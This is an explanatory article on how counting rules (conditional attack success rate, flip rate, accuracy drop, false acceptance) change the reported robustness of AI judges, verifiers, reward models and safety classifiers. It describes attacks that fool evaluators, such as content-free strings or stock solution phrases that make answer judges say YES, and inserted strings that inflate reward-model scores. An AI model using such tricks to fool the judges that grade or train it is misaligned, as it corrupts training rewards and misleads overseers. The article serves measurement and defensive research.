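# How metric choices change the reported robustness of AI judges and classifiers

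## What does a robustness score for a judge or classifier measure?

An evaluator is an AI model that judges text, usually written by another AI model. It might decide whether an answer to a math question is right, or whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Evaluators make mistakes, and people can provoke some of them on purpose. Adding a few words, or submitting a response with no content, may be enough to change a verdict from "wrong" to "right" or from "harmful" to "harmless". An evaluator is robust to the extent that its verdicts stay correct when someone tries this.

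Papers tend to report robustness as one percentage, most often an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of cases on which an attack counts as successful. Two research teams can run the same attacks on the same evaluator, record the same verdicts and still report very different rates, because they exclude different cases or because one team counts ten attempts as one. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an evaluator therefore needs to know how the researchers calculated the percentage as well as its size.

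### Kinds of evaluator and their uses

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, grading criteria, perhaps some worked examples) and returns an evaluation. The judgement is pointwise with one sample, pairwise with two and listwise with more. The output may be a score, a ranking or a choice of the best candidates. Successful attacks are easiest to count when the judge gives a yes or no on a single sample, because the only question is whether the verdict changed. With a score from 1 to 5, someone must first set a threshold for success, such as by deciding whether a rise from 3 to 4 counts.

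The word "judge" usually means a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. A verifier checks an answer against a reference solution. Some verifiers are sets of hand-written rules, which need little compute. However, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they often fail to recognise a correct answer in a different mathematical form and cannot properly grade open-ended answers. Generative verifiers are meant to address these limits by using a language model to compare the answer with the reference, given the question. A reward model produces the score that a training procedure tries to increase, and a safety classifier labels whether a request or a reply breaks a content policy. These categories overlap. For example, Zhao and colleagues call the verifiers they test "generative reward models" because their verdicts are used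 directly in training.

A verdict probably has its most direct effect in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes an answer, the verifier returns YES or NO, and the training software converts this into a reward of 1 or 0. The model's parameters are then adjusted to make answers that received a 1 more likely, so a mistaken YES reinforces a wrong answer. Judges also supply rewards where no reference answer exists. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training two open models on a collection of chatbot conversations, with rewards from judges that use rubrics (lists of grading criteria).

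Benchmarks and leaderboards use judges to grade or rank whole models, so a model that can fool the judge gets a higher rank than it deserves. In safety testing, researchers send a model risky requests, often reworded to get round its refusals, and a judge decides which replies are unsafe. Researchers automate this step because there are so many replies to grade. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, applies 21 attack methods to 538 base queries to produce 8,877 versions of them. It also checks the automatic judges against reference labels. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) also covers judges used outside the laboratory as online guardrails, which filter live traffic between users and a model.

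A guardrail and a benchmark may use the same classifier, but a mistake has different consequences in each. If the classifier labels a harmful reply as safe, the guardrail lets the reply through to the user. In the benchmark, the same mistake makes the tested model look safer than it is.

### Two kinds of error, and their unstable names

The clean input is the case before any attack or rewording, and clean correctness is whether the evaluator gives the right verdict on it. A flip is a change of verdict between the clean input and the attacked input. A judge that wrongly accepts an answer on the clean input and still accepts it under attack has made an error without a flip. A clumsy attack can also flip a wrong verdict into a right one.

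An evaluator makes a false acceptance when it passes something it should reject, such as a wrong answer or a harmful reply, and a false rejection when it rejects something it should pass.

The literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and their meaning depends on what each paper treats as the positive. Zhao and colleagues treat a YES to an answer as the positive. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a later study of answer judges, does the same. In both papers, a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Eiras and colleagues, who write about safety classifiers, treat unsafe text as the positive. Their false negative rate is the share of unsafe examples that the classifier labels safe, which is false acceptance, and their false positive rate is the share of safe examples that it labels unsafe. In one of their baseline measurements, without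 any attack, the open classifier WildGuard had a false negative rate of 0.02 and a false positive rate of 0.12 on 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses. It passed one unsafe response and flagged six safe ones. A reader who applied the answer-judge convention to these figures would take 0.12, rather than 0.02, as the rate of false acceptance.

"Positive" has another meaning in safety testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an attack on a chatbot worked, and there "positive indicates a successful attack". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way. A false positive is then an attack that the judge counts as successful although the chatbot's reply was harmless, so "false success" is a clearer name. As text classification, this is the same error as a content filter's false rejection, because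 both treat harmless text as harmful. The filter's error denies a user a legitimate reply, while the judge's error inflates the attack's score.

| Task of the evaluator | The "positive" | "False positive" | "False negative" | Papers with this usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade an answer | An accepted answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Zhao and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Classify text as safe or unsafe | Unsafe text | False rejection | False acceptance | Eiras and colleagues |
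| Decide whether an attack on another model worked | A successful attack | False success | A successful attack that goes uncounted | Chouldechova and colleagues; *A Coin Flip for Safety* |

### The outcome table

A published robustness rate summarizes a longer record of verdicts. In its fullest form, this record is a table with one row per case, a column for the evaluator's verdict on the clean input, and a column for its verdict on each attempt with each attack. Let *y(i)* be the right verdict on case *i*, *v(i, 0)* the evaluator's verdict on the clean input, and *v(i, j, t)* its verdict on attempt *t* with attack *j*. The evaluator is correct on the clean input if *v(i, 0) = y(i)*. A flip occurs if *v(i, j, t)* differs from *v(i, 0)*. A false acceptance occurs if the verdict is "accept" while *y(i)* is "reject". Any robustness score based on verdicts is a function of these values.

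In an invented example, a judge grades 20 wrong answers, 16 from dataset A and four from dataset B, and should reject them all. Without an attack, it rejects 14 of the answers from A and two of those from B. Three attacks then each get one attempt at every answer. Attack 1 flips A1, A2 and B1 from rejected to accepted. Attack 2 flips A2, A3, A4 and B1, and attack 3 flips A5 and B2. The four answers that the judge accepted without an attack stay accepted under all three attacks.

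| Answer | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | reject | **accept** | reject | reject |
| A2 | reject | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| A3 | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |
| A4 | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |
| A5 | reject | reject | reject | **accept** |
| A6 to A14 (nine answers) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| A15 and A16 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
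| B1 | reject | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| B2 | reject | reject | reject | **accept** |
| B3 and B4 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

Bold type marks the flips. There is no uncertainty about what the judge did, but the same table yields scores from 18.75% to 67.9%, depending on the counting rule.

To reduce the table to a single number, an author has to decide whether to keep all twenty answers or only the sixteen that the judge rejected without an attack. The author also has to combine the attacks, either by averaging them or by counting an answer as lost if any of them works. If an attacker may try more than once, the author must also choose how to count attempts. With five attempts per attack, the example would have fifteen attack columns instead of three. Dataset A is four times as large as dataset B, so the result also depends on whether the two datasets count equally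 or in proportion to their size.

None of these decisions is wrong in itself, but a reader who has only a score cannot recover the table, from which any of the other scores could be computed. Chouldechova and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to re-analyse published work on attacks. Definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous, and the code released with papers often left out the computation. They write that problems of comparison are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the researchers logged their data at a very granular level. They ran new experiments because the logged data was not enough for the re-analysis they had planned.

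It is also hard to tell from a score's name what it measures. Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate nine studies of attacks that target judges or use them. Six report an attack success rate, which they may not all define the same way, and several of these add another measure, such as how much the attack inflated a score. Of the other three, one reports a false positive rate, one reports the agreement between the judge's preferences and a reference, and one reports the share of text that the judge predicts to be unsafe, for which a *lower* number means a more successful attack.

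### The estimate and the quantity behind it

The right score depends on what one wants to know, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain with a medical comparison. Suppose that in a trial 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients who were never in the trial, so the 65% serves as an *estimate* of the probability of surviving three years in the whole population of patients. Statisticians call that unobserved probability the estimand. One may trust the estimate and still doubt whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects or cost.

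Suppose a clinical trial compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. Both percentages could be accurate, and recruiting ten times as many patients would make them more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless because they estimate different things. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparisons of attack success rates commonly have the same defect.

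Their own running case is the jailbreak, an attack that gets a generative model to comply with a harmful request, with a judge to decide whether it did. They add that the argument extends to other kinds of evaluation, and it carries over without much strain to attacks on the judge itself. To pin down the quantity of interest, one has to specify three things: a criterion of success, a distribution from which the cases come, and the conditions of the attack (what the attacker knows, which resources are available, what is off limits). A further rule settles how the outcomes of single attacks add up to success or failure on a case. With all of that in place, the quantity is a probability,

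*α* = P(the attack succeeds, by the stated criterion and rule, on a case drawn from the stated distribution),

and the attack success rate that a paper prints is an estimate of it,

ASR = (tested cases on which the attack counts as successful) / (tested cases that enter the count).

In the invented example, the twenty wrong answers represent a larger set, perhaps the wrong answers that a model will write during training. A robustness score could estimate what share of those answers would get past the judge if an attacker could pick the best of three attacks for each. It could also estimate how often a single attack overturns a correct verdict. Both are reasonable to measure, but they are different quantities, so comparing one judge's rate on the first with another judge's rate on the second doesn't show which judge is more robust.

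Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the quantities behind the two rates. They pair it with measurement validity, which means that each rate must soundly measure its own quantity. Validity fails if, for example, the test cases do not resemble the cases one cares about, or if the judge scores the attacks incorrectly. The comparison is meaningful when both conditions hold.

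Running an identical test on both systems doesn't guarantee that it measures the same ability in each. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that leaks into the training data of a newer version of a system, so that the score no longer measures the same ability. Similarly, a test with ten fixed strings measures something different on an answer judge whose training data included those strings. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues checked that none of their test responses appeared in the training data for the two judges they trained.

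To be comparable, two rates must mean the same thing. Drawing them from the same cases helps but isn't necessary. Suppose one sample of harmful requests concerns crime and another concerns adult content. If both samples come from real users of a deployed system, a difference between the rates describes how that system behaves in actual use. If dataset builders wrote both lists by their own rules of thumb, the difference may only reflect that one list is harder.

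Confidence intervals don't show whether two studies' rates estimate the same quantity, even when both intervals are equally narrow. Li and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their main rates, with a half-width of at most 3.3 percentage points for their smallest set of cases, but these are useful only for judging sampling variation.

### Two studies of answers without content

Two previously mentioned studies of answer judges include enough detail to show how the counting rules affect scores on real data. Both test models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures illustrate how a metric behaves but don't indicate how good judges are at the end of 2026.

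Zhao and colleagues test twelve judges. Seven are general-purpose models: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 4 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3. The other five are specialised for grading answers, including two that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist the kind of input being tested. Each judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and must output YES or NO. The response is always one of ten strings that contain no answer. Four are non-word symbols, and six are stock phrases that introduce a solution.

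The questions come from five datasets of very unequal size:

- Multi-subject RLVR, general questions from many fields: 6,000
- NaturalReasoning, open-domain questions: 5,000
- MATH, high-school mathematics: 5,000
- GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic: 1,319
- AIME 1983–2024, competition mathematics: 933

That makes 18,252 questions and, with ten responses to each, 182,520 verdicts per judge. The general-purpose judges all use the same prompt, while the specialised judges keep their default prompts. Each judge evaluates each response once, at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

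This test has no clean condition to compare against, because the string is the entire response. The judge did not first reject an ordinary wrong answer, so there is no verdict to flip. Every YES is a false acceptance, and the rate is the number of YES verdicts divided by the number of questions in the dataset. For each judge, the paper reports fifty of these rates, one for each pairing of string and dataset, followed by the mean and the highest of the ten rates on each dataset. Because each rate combines all the questions in a dataset, the rates do not show whether two strings fool a judge on the same questions or on different ones.

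Li and colleagues, in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, use those ten strings as a baseline and compare them with much larger pools of short responses. They test six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and four specialised ones on AIME, MATH, GSM8K and Multi-subject RLVR. Each general-purpose judge has its own pool for each dataset, and the pools differ in size; the one for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH holds 936 responses. They test the specialised judges with responses they had collected on the general-purpose models.

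The verdict in this study is the sign of one number. Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a score to every candidate word. The authors take the score for "No" and subtract the score for "Yes",

*F* = *z*(No) − *z*(Yes),

and read a positive *F* as a rejection and a negative *F* as an acceptance. An attack flips the verdict when it pushes *F* from above zero to below it.

Unlike the earlier study, this one includes a column of results without an attack. The main text calculates the rate only over prompts that the judge correctly rejected before the attack, which leaves between 887 prompts (on AIME) and 11,400 (on MATH). The appendix instead divides by all evaluation prompts that contain an incorrect answer. This small inconsistency changes what the rate estimates, and the two definitions are certain to give the same result only for a judge that rejects every incorrect answer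 before any attack.

In the main tests, the short response replaces the whole answer, as it does in the study by Zhao and colleagues. A separate test appends the short response to a wrong solution. In that test, the authors skip pairings in which the appended string contains the right answer, since a judge that accepts it may be correct. They report the share of prompts that a single response flips and the share that at least one response in the pool flips. They call the second share an "ensemble" false positive rate, although it doesn't involve a group of judges voting. They also plan to give researchers who register a record of flips for each pairing of prompt and response, which would be a full outcome table.

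The two studies have four dataset names in common, but a shared name is not enough to make their results directly comparable. Li and colleagues count as many as 11,400 prompts on MATH, more than twice the 5,000 questions that Zhao and colleagues drew from it, so "the false positive rate on MATH" refers to a different set of cases in each paper.

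## What changes when only the cases the evaluator first got right are counted?

Researchers who attack an evaluator often leave out the cases that it judged wrongly before the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) on the remaining cases is called the conditional ASR. It separates errors caused by the attack from errors the evaluator was already making. However, it doesn't show how common those earlier errors were, and two evaluators that made different errors before the attack are scored on different cases.

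### Measures from the same verdicts

With one attack and one attempt per case, every case falls into one of four groups:

- *K* (kept): right when clean and right under attack
- *L* (lost): right when clean, wrong under attack
- *G* (gained): wrong when clean, right under attack
- *S* (still wrong): wrong both times

The letters stand for the number of cases in each group, and *N* is the total. In the twenty-answer example, attack 2 flips the judge's verdict on four of the sixteen answers it had correctly rejected. The other twelve stay rejected, and the four that the judge had wrongly accepted stay accepted. So *K* = 12, *L* = 4, *G* = 0 and *S* = 4.

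| Measure | Formula | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (*K* + *L*) / *N* | 16/20 = 80% |
| Conditional ASR | *L* / (*K* + *L*) | 4/16 = 25% |
| Total error under attack | (*L* + *S*) / *N* | 8/20 = 40% |
| Net accuracy drop | (*L* − *G*) / *N* | 4/20 = 20 points |
| Flip rate | (*L* + *G*) / *N* | 4/20 = 20% |
| Robust accuracy | *K* / *N* | 12/20 = 60% |

Two of these are tied to the clean accuracy by a simple product:

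robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − conditional ASR).

For attack 2, that is 80% × 75% = 60%. The total error also depends on the gained cases:

total error under attack = 1 − robust accuracy − *G*/*N*.

Assuming that cases wrong at the start stay wrong, so that *G* is zero, simplifies the arithmetic. The net drop then equals the flip rate, and the total error is one minus robust accuracy. The assumption is reasonable for the twenty answers because the judge should reject all of them and the attacks push it towards acceptance, so an answer it already accepts will probably stay accepted. The assumption is riskier when the test set also contains right answers, because the same push can turn a false rejection into a correct acceptance.

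Suppose attack 2 had also corrected two of the four clean errors. The conditional ASR would still be 25% and the robust accuracy 60%, but the flip rate would rise to 30%, the accuracy drop would shrink to 10 points, and the total error would fall to 30%. When there are only two possible verdicts, a reader can calculate the share of lost cases as half the sum of the flip rate and the accuracy drop (20%), and the share of gained cases as half their difference (10%).

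### Why researchers leave out the clean errors

If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers without any attack, its total error under an attack that has no effect is still 40%, which makes the attack look moderately successful. The conditional attack success rate (ASR), which counts only the cases the judge first got right, is correctly zero.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which compares language-model judges with purpose-built safety classifiers, calculates ASR only over the malicious samples that a system flags without an attack, because the attack can't be credited with misses that happen anyway. The study also reports each system's clean detection rate, *T*, which is the share of malicious samples it flags without an attack. Readers can use this to calculate the share of all malicious samples that gets through under attack. For a conditional ASR of *C*, that share is 1 − *T*(1 −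 *C*), again assuming that samples missed without an attack are also missed under attack.

The convention is older than AI judges. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision models that report a confidence, skips questions the model already gets wrong and cites TextAttack, a software library for attacking text classifiers, as the precedent. Skipping these cases also saves computing time when attacking text classifiers, because many attacks search through rewordings of a text until the label changes, and a text that already has the wrong label needs no search.

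According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), attack success rate (ASR) in classification tasks covers only cases that the model originally classified correctly, whereas in jailbreak research it is one minus the refusal rate on harmful requests. The jailbreak definition therefore counts a request as a successful attack even if the model would have answered it without a jailbreak. Research on judges draws on both fields, so readers can't tell from the term "ASR" alone which denominator was used.

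Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, counts an attack on a judge as successful if it changes the score by at least two points or changes the result of a comparison between two answers. The denominator is every prompt tested, 50 for each task, so the measure is closer to a flip rate than to a conditional ASR. An attack that accidentally corrects a wrong comparison also counts as a success, and it lowers the thesis's estimate of robustness, which is one minus the ASR.

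### How a less accurate judge can look more robust

Suppose one judge has a clean accuracy of 60% and a conditional ASR of 10%, and another has 95% and 20%. The first looks twice as robust by conditional ASR, but its robust accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%, compared with 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% for the second. Someone who needs correct verdicts under attack would be better off with the second. With the same conditional ASR, the first judge would need a clean accuracy of more than 84% to match the second's robust accuracy.

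If the cases the judges first got wrong stay wrong, 54% and 76% are also their accuracies under attack. If the attack corrects some of those cases, the accuracies are higher. The weaker judge could match the stronger one only if the attack corrected at least 22 of the weaker judge's 40 clean errors per hundred cases, which would be unusual for an attack.

The lower conditional ASR may not even mean that the first judge resists the attack better. Suppose both judges grade the same 100 cases. The first gets only the 60 easiest right, and the second gets those 60 and 35 harder ones right. The attack flips six of the first judge's correct verdicts, for a conditional ASR of 10%. It flips 19 of the second judge's, six on the easy cases and 13 on the harder ones, for a conditional ASR of 20%. On the 60 cases that both judged correctly, both have a conditional ASR of 10%. The second judge's overall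 rate is higher only because it includes harder cases that the first judge got wrong before the attack.

This selection effect appears whenever the cases that are hard for a judge are also those where its verdict is easiest to flip. That seems likely when the verdict depends on the sign of a number, such as the difference between the "No" and "Yes" scores in the AdvJudge-Zero study by Li and colleagues. If that difference is only just above zero for a correct rejection, a small decrease reverses the verdict. A weaker judge gets many of these borderline cases wrong even without an attack, so they are excluded from its count.

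The subsets can also differ greatly in size. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 chatbot replies with human labels. Recall (the share of harmful replies recognised) ranged from 0.06 to 0.65 across three language-model judges. A conditional ASR would therefore cover about 6% of the harmful replies for the judge with the lowest recall, presumably the most blatant ones, and 65% for the judge with the highest.

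One remedy is to compute every judge's rate on the cases that all of them got right. This makes the comparison fair on those cases but discards the rest. In the example, it drops the 35 harder cases, so the results no longer show that the second judge can handle most of them even under attack. The shared subset also shrinks as judges are added. If ten judges each had a clean accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, only about 35% of the cases would remain. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the loss would probably be smaller, but a single weak judge can still remove most of the difficult cases from the comparison. A judge's published rate would also change whenever someone added another judge.

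I would rather see the conditional attack success rate reported with the clean accuracy than results on a shared subset alone, because readers can calculate robust accuracy from the first two numbers.

### What an accuracy drop leaves out

The net accuracy drop needs no exclusions, because accuracy before and after the change is measured on the same cases. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) use it for reward models in *reWordBench*. They start from RewardBench, an existing test in which each case has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model is right if it gives the better response the higher score. They then apply 28 transformations that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and, for computer code, renamed variables. They pool the drop over all cases to which a transformation applies.

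The ten reward models tested included seven that output a score directly and three that express a preference as text. Of the seven, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the original pairs would therefore often mean missing a more accurate one for reworded inputs.

The drop also has a weakness as a basis for ranking. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The penalised model has the smaller drop in all four categories of the test.

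| Category | Standard model: original → transformed (drop) | Penalised model: original → transformed (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3 points) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9 points) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6 points) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7 points) |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2 points) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8 points) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7 points) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8 points) |

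On Safety, the penalised model loses less accuracy under the transformations than the standard model, partly because it starts lower, and it still ends up less accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a robustness metric needs to be paired with a quality metric, and they suggest that the Safety result may reflect the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data. In the other three categories, the penalised model both loses less accuracy and ends up more accurate after the transformations.

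Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy adjusts for the models' different starting points. *JevAdvBench* reports this ratio as the "performance drop rate", which it takes from an earlier benchmark, PromptRobust. The ratio equals the conditional ASR if there are no gained cases and is lower otherwise. On Safety, the ratio is about 11% for the standard model and 7% for the penalised one, so their conditional ASRs are at least that high.

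The attack success rate (ASR) among cases the evaluator first got right, called the conditional ASR, can be much higher than the drop in accuracy. A judge that tosses a coin has an accuracy of about 50% with or without an attack, so its expected drop is zero, but its flip rate and conditional ASR are both 50%.

### What a flip rate leaves out

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) shows that drops and flips can be only loosely connected. Zhao and Yang gave four small models 300 cases each: 100 questions about biomedical research, 100 medical exam questions and 100 tweets to classify by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. In one condition, they put a false health claim in front of the prompt, with a note that evidence did not support it. The measures are the same as for AI judges, although these models were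 not judging other models' work.

Under the false claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.0 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8.0. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano flipped more correct answers, while Qwen more often moved from one wrong answer to another. Every task had three or four answer options, which made such moves possible.

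The published totals don't establish it, though. Qwen's accuracy on the exam questions rose by two points, so at least two of its flips turned a wrong answer into a right one, and there may have been many more. Each model had about 58 flips, so Qwen could have lost 20 to 38 correct answers, and GPT-4.1-Nano 24 to 41. That puts the conditional rate at 11% to 21% for Qwen and 12% to 21% for GPT-4.1-Nano. The two models' accuracy drops differ by six cases out of 300. A count of flips in each direction would have shown which model lost more.

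A flip rate also has the advantage that it can be measured without knowing the right verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses this to test safety judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written policy. The researchers reword the policy but keep the record the same. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording meant the same as the original, so the verdict should not change.

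The reference point is the judge's own earlier verdict. Each judge sees the original policy three times at temperature 0, and the majority verdict becomes the anchor. The three runs don't always agree, even with identical input. Weng and colleagues call this disagreement jitter and subtract it:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − disagreement between identical runs.

Subtracting the rate at which identical runs disagree can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after rewording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4.3%. But identical runs disagreed 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The excess rate was therefore 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some kinds of rewording had larger effects. Moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section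 at the front gave DeepSeek-V3.2 an excess rate of 9.1%, and restructuring the sentences gave Gemini 3 Flash one of 10.4%.

Because the anchor may not be the correct verdict, a judge can be consistently wrong and still get a perfect score. A judge that called every record safe would never flip. Weng and colleagues guard against this with a second test that replaces a strict policy with a lenient one. Flips are expected here, since a flip is an error only if the correct verdict stayed the same. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all from unsafe to safe.

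Researchers also have to decide how to count replies that contain no readable verdict. For Gemini 3 Flash, 153 of 735 replies to reworded policies were malformed. The excess flip rate is 7.6% if these replies are excluded and 26.6% if they all count as flips. The study reports both figures, which is useful because neither is obviously right. An unreadable reply isn't a changed verdict, but an automated pipeline can't use it.

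Jitter also creates a problem for conditional ASR. Some cases are counted only because the evaluator happened to get them right on the one clean run, and it will get a few of them wrong on a second run even without an attack. An attack that does nothing can therefore have a conditional ASR above zero. *JevAdvBench* addresses this by sending the clean question and the attacked version three times each. A question counts if at least two clean answers are right, and the attack succeeds if at least two attacked answers are wrong.

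### When the evaluator gives a score

When a judge gives scores, a researcher must also choose between reporting how often an attack works and how far it moves the score. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports both. Its test framework, RobustJudge, has 15 attacks, eight defences and eight tasks, ranging from translation to mathematics. For each case, the researchers generate a deliberately poor answer and check by hand that it is poor. An attack then modifies the answer, and the judge scores it before and after, typically from 1 to 10.

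Some attacks rewrite the answer and may really improve it. To allow for this, a separate automatic measure estimates the quality of the content on a scale from 0 to 1, and the authors subtract any change in it:

shift = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (content quality after − content quality before).

Their severity measure, iSDR, is the average of these shifts. The ASR is the share of cases with a shift above zero.

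Across seven attacks and ten judges, JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained for judging, had the lowest mean ASR at 62.26%. GPT-4o had a mean ASR of 71.26% but the smallest average shift. Both can be true because the ASR doesn't measure the size of a shift. Suppose the attacks, without changing the content, raise 60 of 100 scores by four points on one judge and 70 of 100 by one point on another. The first judge has the lower ASR (60% against 70%) but the larger average shift (0.24 against 0.07). GPT-5 is a more extreme case of frequent but small shifts, with a mean ASR of 82.82% and an average shift of 0.118.

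If the scores feed an average, as on many leaderboards, the size of the shift matters more. If there is a pass mark, neither measure is quite right. A rise from 2 to 3 counts fully towards the ASR, but a poor answer that scores 3 still fails if the pass mark is higher. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score need not change a decision.

Because any shift above zero counts as a success, an attack can succeed without changing the judge's score if it slightly lowers the measured quality of the content. Appending irrelevant text to a translation could do this. I can't tell how often this happened, but it would raise the ASR far more than it would raise the average shift.

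Neither of RobustJudge's main success rates requires the judge to be right before the attack, and its earlier errors affect the two rates in opposite ways. When the judge scores one answer at a time, a poor answer that already has a 10 can't score higher. The attack then counts as a failure unless the content measure falls, and because the case stays in the denominator, an overgenerous judge looks more robust than it is.

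In the pairwise version of the attack success rate (ASR), the judge chooses between the attacked answer and a good reference answer, once in each order. Every failure to choose the reference counts as a success for the attack, even if the judge would have failed without the attack, so the pairwise ASR is the total error rate under attack. A judge that always preferred the answer shown first would have a pairwise ASR of 50% with or without an attack. The strongest attack in the study reached 51.06%, but that figure doesn't show how much the attack contributed unless the clean error rate is also reported.

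### When the denominator matters

Some tests don't need to be limited to the cases the evaluator first got right. When the whole response is a symbol or a stock phrase, for example, there is no unaltered response for the evaluator to have judged first. Someone who only wants to know how many bad answers will get through needs the total error, whatever caused it.

Conditioning makes little difference if clean errors are rare. With 2% clean errors, for example, a conditional ASR of 90% becomes a total error of 90.2%. In a separate test in the AdvJudge-Zero study, the judges accepted at most 2% of ordinary wrong answers before an attack, so the study's two definitions of the denominator probably gave almost the same main results. Li and colleagues seem to have used every prompt they hadn't set aside for training, as the appendix says. They had set aside 5% of AIME and MATH, and the prompt counts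 in the main text are the other 95%.

Their test of a reward model is different. They took short strings that had fooled a small judge and inserted them into responses for LMUnit-70B, a much larger model that scores responses from 1 to 5. All the responses were ones that RewardBench labels as rejected, so they should have scored low, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a false acceptance. The reported false acceptance rate is 80.9% with the inserted strings and 37.7% without them.

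At face value, the attack accounts for 43.2 points of the 80.9%. If the responses that the model overrated before the attack stayed overrated, the attack overturned 43.2 of every 62.3 correct verdicts, a conditional ASR of about 69%. Quoting only the 80.9% would attribute to the attack many errors that the reward model makes on its own.

The 80.9% figure is the average of six rates, one for each string length. Each rate is for the most successful string of that length, so the average is a poor guide to how well a typical string works.

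The percentages also don't fit the stated sample of 100 responses, which could only produce whole-number percentages for a single string. The unattacked 37.7% matches 20 out of 53. The six attacked rates match 20 divided by the number of strings tested at each length, for example 20/27 = 74.1% and 20/31 = 64.5%. If the rates were calculated this way, the denominator was strings rather than responses, and 80.9% and 37.7% are shares of different things. The average score also rose, from 2.68 to 4.16, so the strings probably did have an effect, but I wouldn't rely on the 43-point difference to measure its size.

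## Can an evaluator look robust because it rejects almost everything?

An evaluator that rejects every input has a false acceptance rate of 0% under any attack. Its conditional ASR on bad cases is also 0%, because it rejects all of them before the attack and after it. It is useless, since it rejects every good case too, but a test set made up only of bad cases can't reveal this. The two error rates have separate denominators:

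false acceptance rate = bad cases accepted / all bad cases

false rejection rate = good cases rejected / all good cases

Such evaluators appear in published comparisons. *Safe responses matter* (2026) tests guardrails for models that take images as well as text, and one of its baseline methods rejected every safe request.

### A poor judge with a low false acceptance rate

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, as judges of responses without content. The smallest model had the lowest false acceptance rate. The rate averaged 12.6% for the 7-billion model and 66.8% for the 72-billion model.

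On ordinary answers, though, the smallest model was a very poor judge. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered YES and NO at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose people reject 60 of 100 answers and a judge rejects all 100. They agree on 60% of the answers, but chance alone would also produce 60% agreement, so kappa is 0.

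The 0.5-billion-parameter judge had a kappa of 0.10 with human labels on 500 answers, while the six larger Qwen judges had kappas between 0.80 and 0.88. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of answer judges, was 55%.

This judge used both verdicts rather than always saying NO. Zhao and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages a score for accepted answers and a score for rejected ones. A judge that always gave the same verdict and was right 55% of the time would have a macro F1 of about 36%, while this one had 49.5%. Its verdicts had little relation to whether the answer was right, so its low false acceptance rate on empty responses is weak evidence of any skill at grading.

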